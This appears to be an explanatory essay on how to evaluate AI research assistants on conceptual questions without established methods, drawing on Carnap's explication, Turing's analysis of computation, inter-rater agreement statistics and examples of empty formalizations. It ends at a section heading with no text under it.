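# Evaluating AI research assistants on problems that lack established methods

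## What is a research problem without established methods?

An AI research assistant is a program, usually a large language model with access to search and code, that does part of a researcher's work. It can summarise the literature, propose ideas, run experiments, and write proofs and papers. Its work is easiest to judge in fields that already have a way to tell good work from bad. A chemist can repeat a reaction, and a mathematician can check a proof. Other problems have no such procedure. People who ask what makes an election fair, or what it means for a program to have a goal, disagree about the answer and often about what would count as an answer. An assistant can produce definitions, arguments and equations on these subjects in minutes, but it is hard to tell which of them help.

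In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a collection of critiques with expert scores, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to a correct answer and no widely accepted method exists for reaching one. People can still make progress on such questions by considering and debating arguments.

The word "realistic" is needed because some conceptual questions do have a correct answer that nobody can look up yet, such as what the world will be like in fifty years. The requirement of progress by argument excludes matters of taste. Cooper and colleagues support this requirement by pointing out that few large debates in philosophy have ended, yet both sides recognise many of the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. This is decent evidence that people can sort arguments, but weaker evidence that well-sorted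 arguments lead to better answers, which the group adopts as a working thesis.

A single subject can contain both conceptual and ordinary questions. In voting theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one choice, a proof settles the mathematical question of whether a set of axioms (formal requirements on a voting rule) is inconsistent. But the field also has to ask whether a formalization, meaning a precise definition offered in place of an informal idea, faithfully represents the intuitive concept, and this question is conceptual. For example, a theorist might formalize "the rule treats voters equally" as "the result stays the same when any two voters swap ballots". The consequences of that condition are theorems. Simple majority rule satisfies the condition, yet it can let a permanent minority lose every vote, and no theorem settles whether that minority has been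 treated equally.

The distinction does not depend on difficulty. Cooper and colleagues named the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as a typical non-conceptual question when nobody could answer it. AI has since proved famous conjectures, including this one. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Several independent programs checked the proof within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Human experts still had to check that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, and no program can do the corresponding job of choosing the right concept of fairness or agency.

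### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, have their own vocabulary for problems without established methods, because many of them hope to hand their research to AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use a scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks, which they credit to Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Anyone can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, and experts reliably agree on it. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ over them.

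Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Repeated testing corrected this mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to work less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They also expect AI-written research to be harder to judge than human research.

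Conceptual questions and hard-to-supervise tasks overlap but are not the same. Historians can call the old consensus on the aether flawed because they can compare it with later physics. For a conceptual question, such a comparison may never be possible. Whether experts agree or disagree, an observer can't easily tell if their judgment is biased, merely noisy, or fine.

Training AI for this end of the scale has gone slowly. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made almost no progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labelled answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that work by improving reasoning don't help.

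### Research that experiments can check, and research that they can't

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, they watch a metric, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. In normal science, they ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was good or a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments and formal methods constrain the answers. He includes mathematics in this category. In conceptual research, people have neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on, so they can only think and argue about it. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism.

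Alignment research includes both kinds of problem. Training a model on insecure code and then looking for wider misbehaviour is an ordinary experiment, while trying to formalize agency, or to identify threats from systems that do not exist yet, is conceptual work. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the experimental work. He worries most about evaluating the conceptual work, because he thinks humanity has a weak record of judging such work.

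Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual or not by the checks available to an evaluator, regardless of the mental skill the work required. Relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) had earlier divided the field by activity. Conceptual work clarifies ideas and searches for approaches, while applied work tests ideas and adapts existing fields. Carlsmith's division is more useful for evaluation because it depends on what a grader can check.

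Work can also change class. Some early speculation about deceptive AI became testable once models were capable enough. Leike lists several areas of alignment where researchers have made progress measurable, including weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of the lost performance that a method recovers. Such a metric makes the daily work crisp, but someone still has to judge whether a better score means a safer system, which Bowkis and colleagues class as a difficult fuzzy judgment.

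In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described whole fields without established methods. He used "paradigm" to mean a shared achievement that serves as the model for later problems and solutions. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools dispute the fundamentals and each writer has to rebuild the subject from the beginning.

### What makes a system an agent?

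Suppose a researcher asks an assistant what makes something an agent. People are agents and rocks are not, but thermostats, bacteria, companies and chess programs are harder to classify, and no instrument detects agency. The assistant might summarise the literature. For example, some philosophers call a thing an agent when it is useful to predict its behaviour from beliefs and desires, while others require that it act for reasons. The researcher can check whether the writers held these views, but even a perfect summary may not help answer the question.

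An AI research assistant might respond with a formal definition. For example, it might define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues proposed roughly this definition in 2022, and Carlsmith lists their work among the attempts to formalize agency. If a thermostat is rewired so that its "heat" signal cools the room, it keeps sending the signal as the room gets colder, so it is not an agent under this definition. A person would soon stop. A chess network with fixed weights resembles the thermostat, since it would keep playing the old way under new rules until someone retrained it. Whether the network counts as an agent therefore depends on whether the system includes the training process. The definition makes the puzzle more precise, but the mathematics doesn't settle where the system ends. In a comment under his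 post, adamShimi warns that a formalization tends to look much more serious than the fuzzy intuition beneath it, even though the intuition is what researchers wanted to clarify.

Third, the assistant might offer an argument, for example that flexibility cannot be the full answer because a bacterium swimming towards sugar constantly adjusts its course, and few people would hold it responsible for anything. A critic can reply that the question was not about responsibility.

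That reply suggests the fourth thing an assistant could return, a distinction that dissolves the question. "Agent" may combine several properties: adjusting one's means to an end, having a model of oneself, and being a fit target for blame. The bacterium has only the first. Once someone has said which property matters for their purpose, there may be no further question of whether the bacterium is "really" an agent, though one may remain if the word also stood for something the list leaves out.

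An evaluator can grade quite different things here, and a good mark on one does not carry over to the rest:

- the idea, before anyone carries it out: is it new, and is it worth a month of someone's time to define agency by adaptation?
- the argument: does the case of the bacterium really count against the view?
- the definition: is it precise, and does it pick out what people needed the word "agent" for?
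- the finished project: did the paper built on the definition establish anything?
- the effect on the researcher: does she now see the problem more clearly, and could she explain it without the assistant?

### How evaluators measure judgments

Ground truth is an independently established correct answer used to score output. People who test language models usually assume that every test item has exactly one correct answer, called the "gold label". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this assumption fails. An ambiguous task gives too little information to settle on one interpretation, and a vague task does not make clear where to draw the line. "Is a thermostat an agent?" is both ambiguous and vague. "Agent" could refer to goal-directed behaviour or to responsibility, and even after a grader has chosen goal-directed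 behaviour, it is unclear how much is enough. A grader with only one gold label would mark down a sensible answer that used the other interpretation.

When there is no ground truth, evaluators often write a rubric, which lists the dimensions they will score and what each score means. A rubric for definitions of agency might award points for counting people but not rocks as agents, for being precise, and for saying whether companies are agents. Leike suggests that for parts of alignment research, one could write a rubric, let AI systems optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard to exploit. A rubric makes grading more repeatable, but its dimensions may still be the wrong ones.

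Interpreting any score also requires knowing the chance level, the score that guessing would produce. A judge who picks the better of two essays by tossing a coin is right half the time, so 55% is a poor result on that task. If the judge had to pick the best of ten essays, guessing would be right only 10% of the time, and 55% would be a good result.

Guessing also complicates inter-rater agreement, which is how often or how closely independent judges of the same item agree. Suppose experts A and B each read 100 definitions written by an AI system and decide whether each one clarifies its subject.

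| | B: clarifies | B: does not |
|---|---|---|
| A: clarifies | 10 | 10 |
| A: does not | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But each of them rejects 80% of what they read, and two people who rejected 80% at random would often coincide. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for verdicts of this kind, subtracts that coincidence:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.80, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both experts would accept a definition 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time and both would reject it 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time, so p_e = 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each expert had accepted half of the definitions and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.5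 and kappa 0.6. For scores on a continuous scale, evaluators report other measures, such as the correlation or average difference between two raters' scores.

The same calculation applies to an AI judge, a language model that scores or ranks the work of people or other models. An AI judge that rejected all 100 definitions would match expert A on 80 of them but have a kappa of zero. A high kappa would show that the AI judge and the expert apply similar standards, but not that those standards are good. Two physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed closely about which papers on the aether were sound, and an AI judge that matched their verdicts would have been wrong in the same way, because the aether does not exist.

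## What counts as clarifying a confused subject?

An evaluator grading a definition of agency needs to know what a good definition would achieve. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known answer in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication" and listed four requirements for the new concept.

### Carnap's four requirements

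An explication starts with informal work. The person doing it has to say which use of the old word she means, usually by giving examples of what it covers and what it doesn't. When the logician Alfred Tarski defined truth in the 1930s, he meant "true" as in "true sentence" and not as in "true friend", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap. Then she lays down rules for the new concept, which should have four properties:

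- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Carnap did not ask for close similarity, and he permitted considerable differences.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept, such as a definition, have an exact form that gives it a place in a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people formulate many universal statements. These are empirical laws if the concept is empirical, and theorems if it is logical.
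- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three requirements allow. Carnap looked at the form of its definition and of the laws that connect it with other concepts.

Carnap's favourite example was the word "fish". In everyday speech it once covered whales and seals, because they live in water. Zoologists found that animals living in water have little else in common, whereas cold-blooded vertebrates with gills throughout life share many properties. They therefore adopted the narrower concept, which matches everyday usage less closely but supports more generalisations.

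An exact definition does not guarantee a clearer subject. Carnap noted that psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by describing tests for it exactly, then dropped it when they found no laws connecting it with other quantities.

Carnap was less clear about which requirement matters most. *Broadening Explication*, a doctoral thesis on the method (Österblom, 2025), notes that he once called greater precision the "only essential requirement", yet his examples mostly depend on fruitfulness, and several later philosophers treat fruitfulness as the real aim. Österblom rejects the idea that exactness matters only as a means to fruitfulness. But precision is not enough for grading an AI assistant, because language models write precise definitions so easily that almost all of their answers would pass.

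All four requirements are matters of degree. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) adds that several different replacements for a concept may be adequate, depending on the theory they are used in, because the old concept is inexact. So an evaluator can't grade an explication by comparing it with a single reference answer.

### How Turing explicated "effectively calculable"

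Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of calculation is one of the clearest successes of this kind. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem. They wanted a procedure that would determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is valid, meaning true under every interpretation.

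Mathematicians called a function "effectively calculable" if someone could work out its values by following a definite method, such as long division, that needed no ingenuity. This informal idea was clear enough while people were looking for methods, because anyone could try out a proposed method. But it was too vague for proving that no method exists, because such a proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

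By 1934, Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, had proposed identifying the effectively calculable functions with those expressible in the lambda calculus, his notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, told him that this was thoroughly unsatisfactory and suggested starting instead from axioms for the generally accepted properties of calculability. When Church published his proposal in 1936, he used the general recursive functions, a class that Gödel had defined with systems of equations. Church and his student Stephen Kleene had shown that these were the same functions as those expressible in the lambda calculus. Church also argued that a calculation made of recursive steps must be recursive as a whole, but he gave no independent reason why each step had to be recursive, and Gödel remained unconvinced.

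Turing started with a person. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who calculated with pencil and paper, and Turing asked what such a clerk can do:

1. She writes symbols on paper. The paper might as well be a long tape divided into squares, because nothing essential depends on having two dimensions.
2. She uses a finite number of different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
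3. She can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Nobody can see immediately whether two very long rows of nines are equally long. One has to go along them bit by bit.
4. Her next action depends only on the symbols she is looking at and on her "state of mind", and the number of relevant states is finite.
5. Everything she does breaks down into simple operations, such as changing one symbol, looking at a square a bounded distance away, or changing her state of mind.

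A machine with a finite table of rules can do all of this. To add one to a binary number, for example, it starts at the right-hand digit and follows two rules. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. These rules turn 1011 into 1100. According to the summary in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing argued that machines limited to such operations could do anything a person can do by a definite method.

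Turing offered an alternative for readers who might distrust talk of states of mind. The clerk can stop at any point and leave a replacement a note on how to continue. The note then takes the place of the state of mind. Turing wrote that arguments for such a definition are "bound to be, fundamentally, appeals to intuition", and he did not present any of this as a proof.

Turing's analysis persuaded Gödel, who in 1946 described the result as the first absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion, meaning one that does not depend on the choice of formalism. Turing had proved in an appendix that his machines compute exactly the functions that Church's lambda calculus can express, so Church's definition, which Gödel had rejected, also picked out the right functions. But Church's proposal lacked a convincing reason to think that it left nothing out, and Turing found one by looking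 at what a clerk does. Gödel later disagreed with Turing about the mind, objecting that human mental states might develop without limit, but he did not dispute the account of mechanical procedures.

Emil Post independently described almost the same model as Turing's, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks them. Later definitions based on rewriting strings of text or on simplified computers also gave the same class of functions. This agreement is good but not conclusive evidence that the boundary does not depend on one person's notation, because all the inventors could have overlooked the same kind of method.

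The new concept produced results immediately. One of them, in its modern form, is that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop:

1. Suppose that a program H could do it.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H answers "yes", D runs forever. If H answers "no", D stops.
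4. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H answered "no" and was wrong. If D runs forever, H answered "yes" and was wrong. So H can't exist.

Turing proved a close relative of this theorem. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a particular symbol. A procedure for Hilbert and Ackermann's problem would therefore determine whether any given machine ever prints that symbol, which no machine can do. Church had concluded shortly before that no such procedure exists. Turing's paper also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other machine from a description of it. This is the idea behind the general-purpose computer.

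More results came over the following decades. With an exact concept of a mechanical procedure, Gödel could state his incompleteness theorems for every consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic, not just the systems he had originally studied. In 1900 Hilbert had asked for a general method of deciding which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such method exists.

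Of Carnap's requirements, Turing's concept best satisfies fruitfulness. It is also very exact, since a finite table determines everything a machine does. Turing made some mistakes in the tables he printed and soon published a correction, but the mistakes did not affect the concept.

Similarity is high but not perfect. Nobody has found a function that mathematicians recognise as calculable by a definite method and that no Turing machine can compute. But the new concept also covers functions that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, and a function that returns 1 for every input if a particular unproved conjecture is true and 0 for every input if it is false. One of two trivial programs computes this last function, but nobody knows which. Many people would hesitate to call such a function calculable in the ordinary sense.

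How simple a definition is depends on what it is used for. Turing's machines are easy to describe and to accept as a definition of computation, but they are tedious to use in long proofs, so mathematicians often switch to recursive functions. They lose nothing by switching because the two definitions are equivalent.

### Does explication change the subject?

Logicians had asked Turing's question in nearly mathematical terms. Philosophical questions usually come in ordinary words, and in 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication can't answer them and only changes the subject. In a passage quoted in *Explication Defended* (Maher 2007), he argues that giving formal definitions to someone who wants to understand an everyday concept is like offering a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

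Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but crude. He added that nobody criticises a bacteriologist for cutting samples with a microtome, a precision slicer, instead of learning to use a pocketknife properly. Maher thinks this reply misses the point because the philosopher's problem is about the everyday concept itself, while the bacteriologist's problem was never about pocketknives.

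Carnap also held that many of the old problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear in a more precise one. This is sometimes right. Scientists often say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but in 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several natural assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. In one version of the puzzle, the fact that it rained today supports the joint claim "it rained today and the Moon has an iron core", because it establishes half of it. Whatever supports a joint claim seems to support each of its parts, so today's rain supports the claim that the Moon has an iron core.

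According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's solution was to separate two concepts. In standard notation, P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) is its probability given the evidence E.

- Absolute confirmation: P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold. H is likely, given E.
- Incremental confirmation: P(H | E) > P(H). E makes H more likely than it was.

Suppose rain has a probability of 0.5, the iron core has a probability of 0.1, and the two are independent. The joint claim then has a probability of 0.05. Rain raises that to 0.1, so it confirms the joint claim incrementally, but the probability of the iron core stays at 0.1. The step from a joint claim to its parts works only for absolute confirmation, where the parts of a likely claim must also be likely. The argument uses incremental confirmation in its first step and absolute confirmation in its second.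 Here the exact concepts did help with the original puzzle, which people had stated without any formulas. The confusion was also easy to miss, as Carnap admitted in 1962 that he had failed to keep the two concepts apart in parts of his own 1950 book.

Maher offers a more general reply to Strawson. Suppose the question is whether an ordinary sentence S is true, and someone has settled whether an exact counterpart, S′, is true. This helps, although it doesn't answer the question by itself. Trying to write S′ often reveals that S was ambiguous or incomplete. If the new concepts have matched the old ones in other cases, the answer for S′ is some evidence about S. One can also translate the proof about S′ back into ordinary words and check whether it is still convincing.

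His example is a claim by the philosopher Jean Nicod that a law such as "all crows are black" becomes more probable whenever someone observes a black crow. Anyone who tries to make this claim exact soon notices that its truth depends on what the observer already knows, which Nicod had not specified. The statistician I. J. Good gave a case where the claim fails. An observer knows she lives in one of two worlds. The first has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. She picks a bird at random and gets a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black crow is evidence against the law.

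For the remaining case, where the observer has no background knowledge, Maher defined a numerical measure of confirmation and proved that the exact version of Nicod's claim is still false. He then checked that the proof made sense in everyday terms. An evaluator can make this check as soon as a proof exists, without waiting for anyone to build on it.

Strawson conceded that a formal model can sometimes greatly help resolve an ordinary problem, so the two sides disagree less than the textbook joke suggests. But Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, argue that the defenders of explication still have not dealt with Strawson's problem.

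The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck see a deeper difficulty, which they call the paradox of adequate formalization. A formalization has to be faithful to its target, or it is about something else, but to be useful it also has to reveal something that people could not already see informally. In Carnap's terms, similarity and fruitfulness conflict. They mostly favour fruitfulness and regard some mismatch with the target as the goal of a good explication, but they keep a weak form of similarity, perhaps as continuity of purpose.

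They support this with statistical prediction rules, simple formulas that often beat expert judgment. One such rule correctly distinguishes neurotic from psychotic patients 70% of the time, compared with 55% to 67% for clinicians. This is good evidence that exact tools can improve thinking, but it comes from an area where answers can be checked against ground truth. If a formula predicts diagnoses better than doctors do, nobody needs to ask whether it resembles the doctors' reasoning. Conceptual questions have no such measure of accuracy, so evaluation has to rely more on similarity.

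Turing's example makes the paradox look less severe. His definition stayed close to what clerks do, and the surprises came from the theorems. A definition that is itself surprising is harder to judge. If an assistant's definition of agency implies that companies are agents and toddlers are not, the assistant may have discovered something about agency or described a different property.

### Conceptual problems, deconfusion and understanding

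Carnap's requirements apply to one concept at a time. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan looked at whole theories and measured progress by the problems they solve. These problems can be empirical, such as why the planets move as they do, or conceptual. A theory has an internal conceptual problem if it contradicts itself or its basic terms are vague or circular. It has an external one if it conflicts with another well-supported theory or with accepted views about method or the world. A new theory that removes conceptual problems can be progress even if it explains no new observations.

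A conceptual problem can go away because someone has solved it or because people have stopped minding it. Newton's theory of gravity predicted the motions of the planets extremely well, but it had bodies attracting each other across empty space. Leibniz and others found this unintelligible because they thought that bodies could act only by contact. On Laudan's account, critics were reasonable to count this against the theory. But the objection lost much of its force because physicists got used to action at a distance, well before Einstein's general relativity provided a theory without it.

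An evaluator can still use Laudan's approach by asking for a list of the contradictions and ambiguities that existed before a contribution and those that exist after it, including any new ones. Laudan had no simple procedure for weighing the items, though, and one serious contradiction might matter more than many minor problems.

Nate Soares (2018) proposed a more personal standard in *2018 update: our new research directions*. He led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment. He called its aim "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

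Soares gives the example of infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals zero. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, from the late nineteenth century, resolves the puzzle. Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off. Eight extra objects can join the list 1, 2, 3 and so on if every number moves up eight places, so adding eight leaves the size unchanged. Subtracting infinity from infinity, however, has no single answer. Removing every number from the list leaves nothing, while removing only those above eight leaves eight numbers. By twenty, Soares could think clearly about this because he had learned Cantor's concepts, not because he was a better mathematician than Cantor. He infers that people can pass deconfusion on to others.

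Unlike Carnap's standard, this one considers whether people still talk nonsense about the original subject, which they might do even with a concept that is exact and produces many theorems. Progress can also count as deconfusion without producing a full theory. Soares gives the example of logical induction, MIRI's account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. He calls it an interesting hint about why people say "probably" in mathematics, but not a complete answer.

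The weakness is that someone has to recognise the nonsense. Mathematicians can check Cantor's work, but a group working on agency or alignment may just have learned to speak consistently in its own vocabulary, and its members would feel less confused either way. Soares acknowledged that people had to discern the deconfusion in MIRI's results mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations, and he guessed that most outsiders saw no practical interest in the work. Some years later, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had come to feel that their past alignment research had failed. Their experience shows that researchers can feel a subject growing clearer without producing a useful result. The research may still have clarified something, since one can understand a problem better without solving it.

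The mathematician William Thurston made a similar point about a field that has excellent methods. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. He mentioned the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a computer that worked through a huge number of cases. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because people wanted one that would help them understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about its truth had little to do with the controversy.

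Thurston had learned this partly from his own career. In the 1970s he rapidly proved a series of theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then began to leave the area. His papers were hard for outsiders to follow, and people told one another that he was about to finish the subject. Thurston concluded that his colleagues had wanted understanding more than answers. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into lectures, notes and students, so that others could learn his way of thinking. The work on foliations was very successful by the usual measures, since the theorems were new and correct, but it helped people in the field less than those measures suggest. An AI system that produces correct results faster than anyone can absorb them could have a similar effect.

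### Which signs appear early?

Some of these standards are easy to apply as soon as a contribution appears. To test exactness, an evaluator can have two people independently apply the definition to the same cases and compare their verdicts. To test similarity, she can check the definition against cases that everyone already agrees about. She can also take a known puzzle, like Hempel's, and check whether the new concepts remove it. However, a definition can pass the first two tests and still be useless, for instance if it only restates in symbols what people already knew.

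The argument for a definition is also available immediately, and Gödel's reaction suggests that it deserves a lot of weight. Within about two years he saw two equivalent definitions, and he accepted the one whose argument started from undisputed facts about the old concept.

Fruitfulness is the strongest sign, because it is hard to get many good theorems or laws out of a badly chosen concept. It is usually the slowest sign to appear, but some of it can show early. Turing's paper settled a problem that others had posed eight years earlier, so he could not have chosen the problem to suit his definition. An evaluator should give this more weight than theorems about questions the author made up.

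Other signs take longer to appear. In Turing's case, the rival definitions converged within a couple of years because several capable people happened to be working on the same question. It also takes time to find out whether newcomers can learn a concept and then reason well without its inventor. Unplanned applications come last. Matiyasevich's theorem, for example, appeared 34 years after Turing's paper and 16 years after his death.

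A disappointing explication can take just as long to recognise. Carnap's 1950 book included a function called c\* that was meant to measure how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. He defined it exactly, fixing its value for every case. But in an infinite universe c\* gives a universal law a probability of zero, however many observations agree with the law. Carnap knew about this result and tried to work around it. After 1950 he moved on to ever larger families of such functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesian philosophers of science today prefer to treat such functions as the degrees of belief of an ideally rational person, and assume only that these obey some variant of the probability axioms.

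## How can a formalization be correct and still empty?

Calculation can reveal a flaw like the one in Carnap's function c\*, but it cannot reveal that a formalization does not bear on the question somebody wanted to answer. Such a formalization is empty for that question even if its definitions are exact and its theorems follow, though the same equations may be useful for another question.

### Ways to miss the question

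A formalization can test a different property from the one people asked about. Suppose an editor wants to know whether readers will understand an article, and she uses the Flesch readability formula. The score depends only on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word, so "The cat sat on the mat" gets the same score as the meaningless "mat the on sat cat the". The formula is still a decent guide to ordinary prose, because difficult writers tend to use long words and long sentences, but it measures length rather than whether readers will understand.

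A definition can also be empty because it covers everything. A theorist might define an agent as anything whose behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of behaviour. But any behaviour maximises the function that assigns 1 to it and 0 to every alternative. Even a rock lying on the ground counts as an agent, because it maximises the function that assigns 1 to lying on the ground and 0 to everything else. The definition excludes nothing until the theorist restricts which functions are permitted, and then the restriction alone determines what counts as an agent.

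If nothing satisfies a definition, every general claim about the things it defines is trivially true. For example, if no voting rule is fair, it is true both that all fair voting rules are easy to count and that all fair voting rules are hard to count. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. This was a major discovery because people had expected the conditions to be compatible. A theorist who didn't know Arrow's result and used the conditions to define fairness could publish many theorems about voting rules that don't exist.

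Other formalizations only rename the problem. In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a Latinate term for a power to make people sleep. A formula can rename a problem in the same way. Someone who wants to know what makes a life go well may read that each life x has a welfare level W(x), and that x goes better than y exactly when W(x) > W(y). This is precise, but it leaves out what W measures, which is what she wanted to know.

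Finally, a model's assumptions can already contain the answer. Suppose people disagree about whether it is rational to keep a promise when breaking it would benefit the person who made it. A modeller gives every player a large bonus in utility for keeping promises and proves that rational players keep them. The proof is valid, but anyone who doubted the conclusion will also doubt the assumption that players get this bonus. This fault is a matter of degree, since the premises of every valid proof imply its conclusion. Turing's premises were useful because people found them much easier to accept than his conclusion.

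### Shannon's "The Bandwagon"

People made these mistakes with excellent formalisms long before AI. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of communication, which measures the information from a source by how unpredictable its messages are. If message i has probability p_i, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A fair coin toss gives 1 bit of information. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives about 0.47 bits, because the result is less of a surprise on average. Shannon proved that the entropy, H, sets the limit on how far messages can be compressed, and that engineers can send data through a noisy channel with as few errors as they like if they stay below a certain rate. None of this depends on what the messages mean, so "The war is over" and "The kettle is on" carry the same amount of information if each was one of two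 equally likely messages.

Information theory became fashionable, and researchers applied it to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. One paper suggested that it might lead to new studies of birdsong, since birds also have to communicate in noise. *TMI*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, describes how the chairman of a professional group on information theory asked his colleagues in 1955 whether they should follow the theory into these fields. Shannon answered in 1956 with a 573-word note, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that the theory's basic results were aimed in a very specific direction, which might not be relevant to psychology or economics. Applying them elsewhere was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and would take hypotheses and experiments.

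Shannon did expect many of the theory's concepts to prove useful in other fields. Some of the confusion came from its name, which his colleague Robert Fano disliked because the theory is about transmitting information, not about information in general. A psychologist who used H to study meaning would be measuring something other than meaning, and one who just replaced the word "knowledge" with "information" would only be renaming her problem.

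The engineer John Pierce thought renaming was common. In his 1961 introduction to information theory, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology* (2016), he described much of the psychological work as "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas". In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (1973), he added that most papers on information theory up to 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. These are an insider's impressions, not a count, but Pierce admired the theory, and nobody in this dispute thought Shannon's theorems were wrong.

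### Quantum mechanics, linearity and locality

In 2025, OpenAI's model GPT-5 proposed a criterion that was supposed to show when a modified version of quantum mechanics conflicts with relativity.

Quantum mechanics describes a system by its state, which determines the probability of each possible measurement result. An operator called the Hamiltonian governs how the state changes over time. In standard quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. This makes the theory linear, meaning that a combination of two states develops into the same combination of what each would have become separately. In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear theory, in which the Hamiltonian includes a term that depends on the current state, for example on the average result that a certain measurement would give.

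Locality is separate from linearity, so a theory can be linear and nonlocal, or nonlinear and local. A Hamiltonian is local if it is a sum of contributions that each involve a single point in space, and nonlocal if any contribution combines quantities at different points.

Relativity enters because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Physicists can therefore slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions should not depend on the slicing. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation makes this requirement precise. It describes how the state of a quantum field changes when a slice is pushed slightly forward at a single point. If x and y are two points on the slice, not even light could travel between them, so pushing at x and then y must give the same state as pushing at y and then x.

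### GPT-5's criterion

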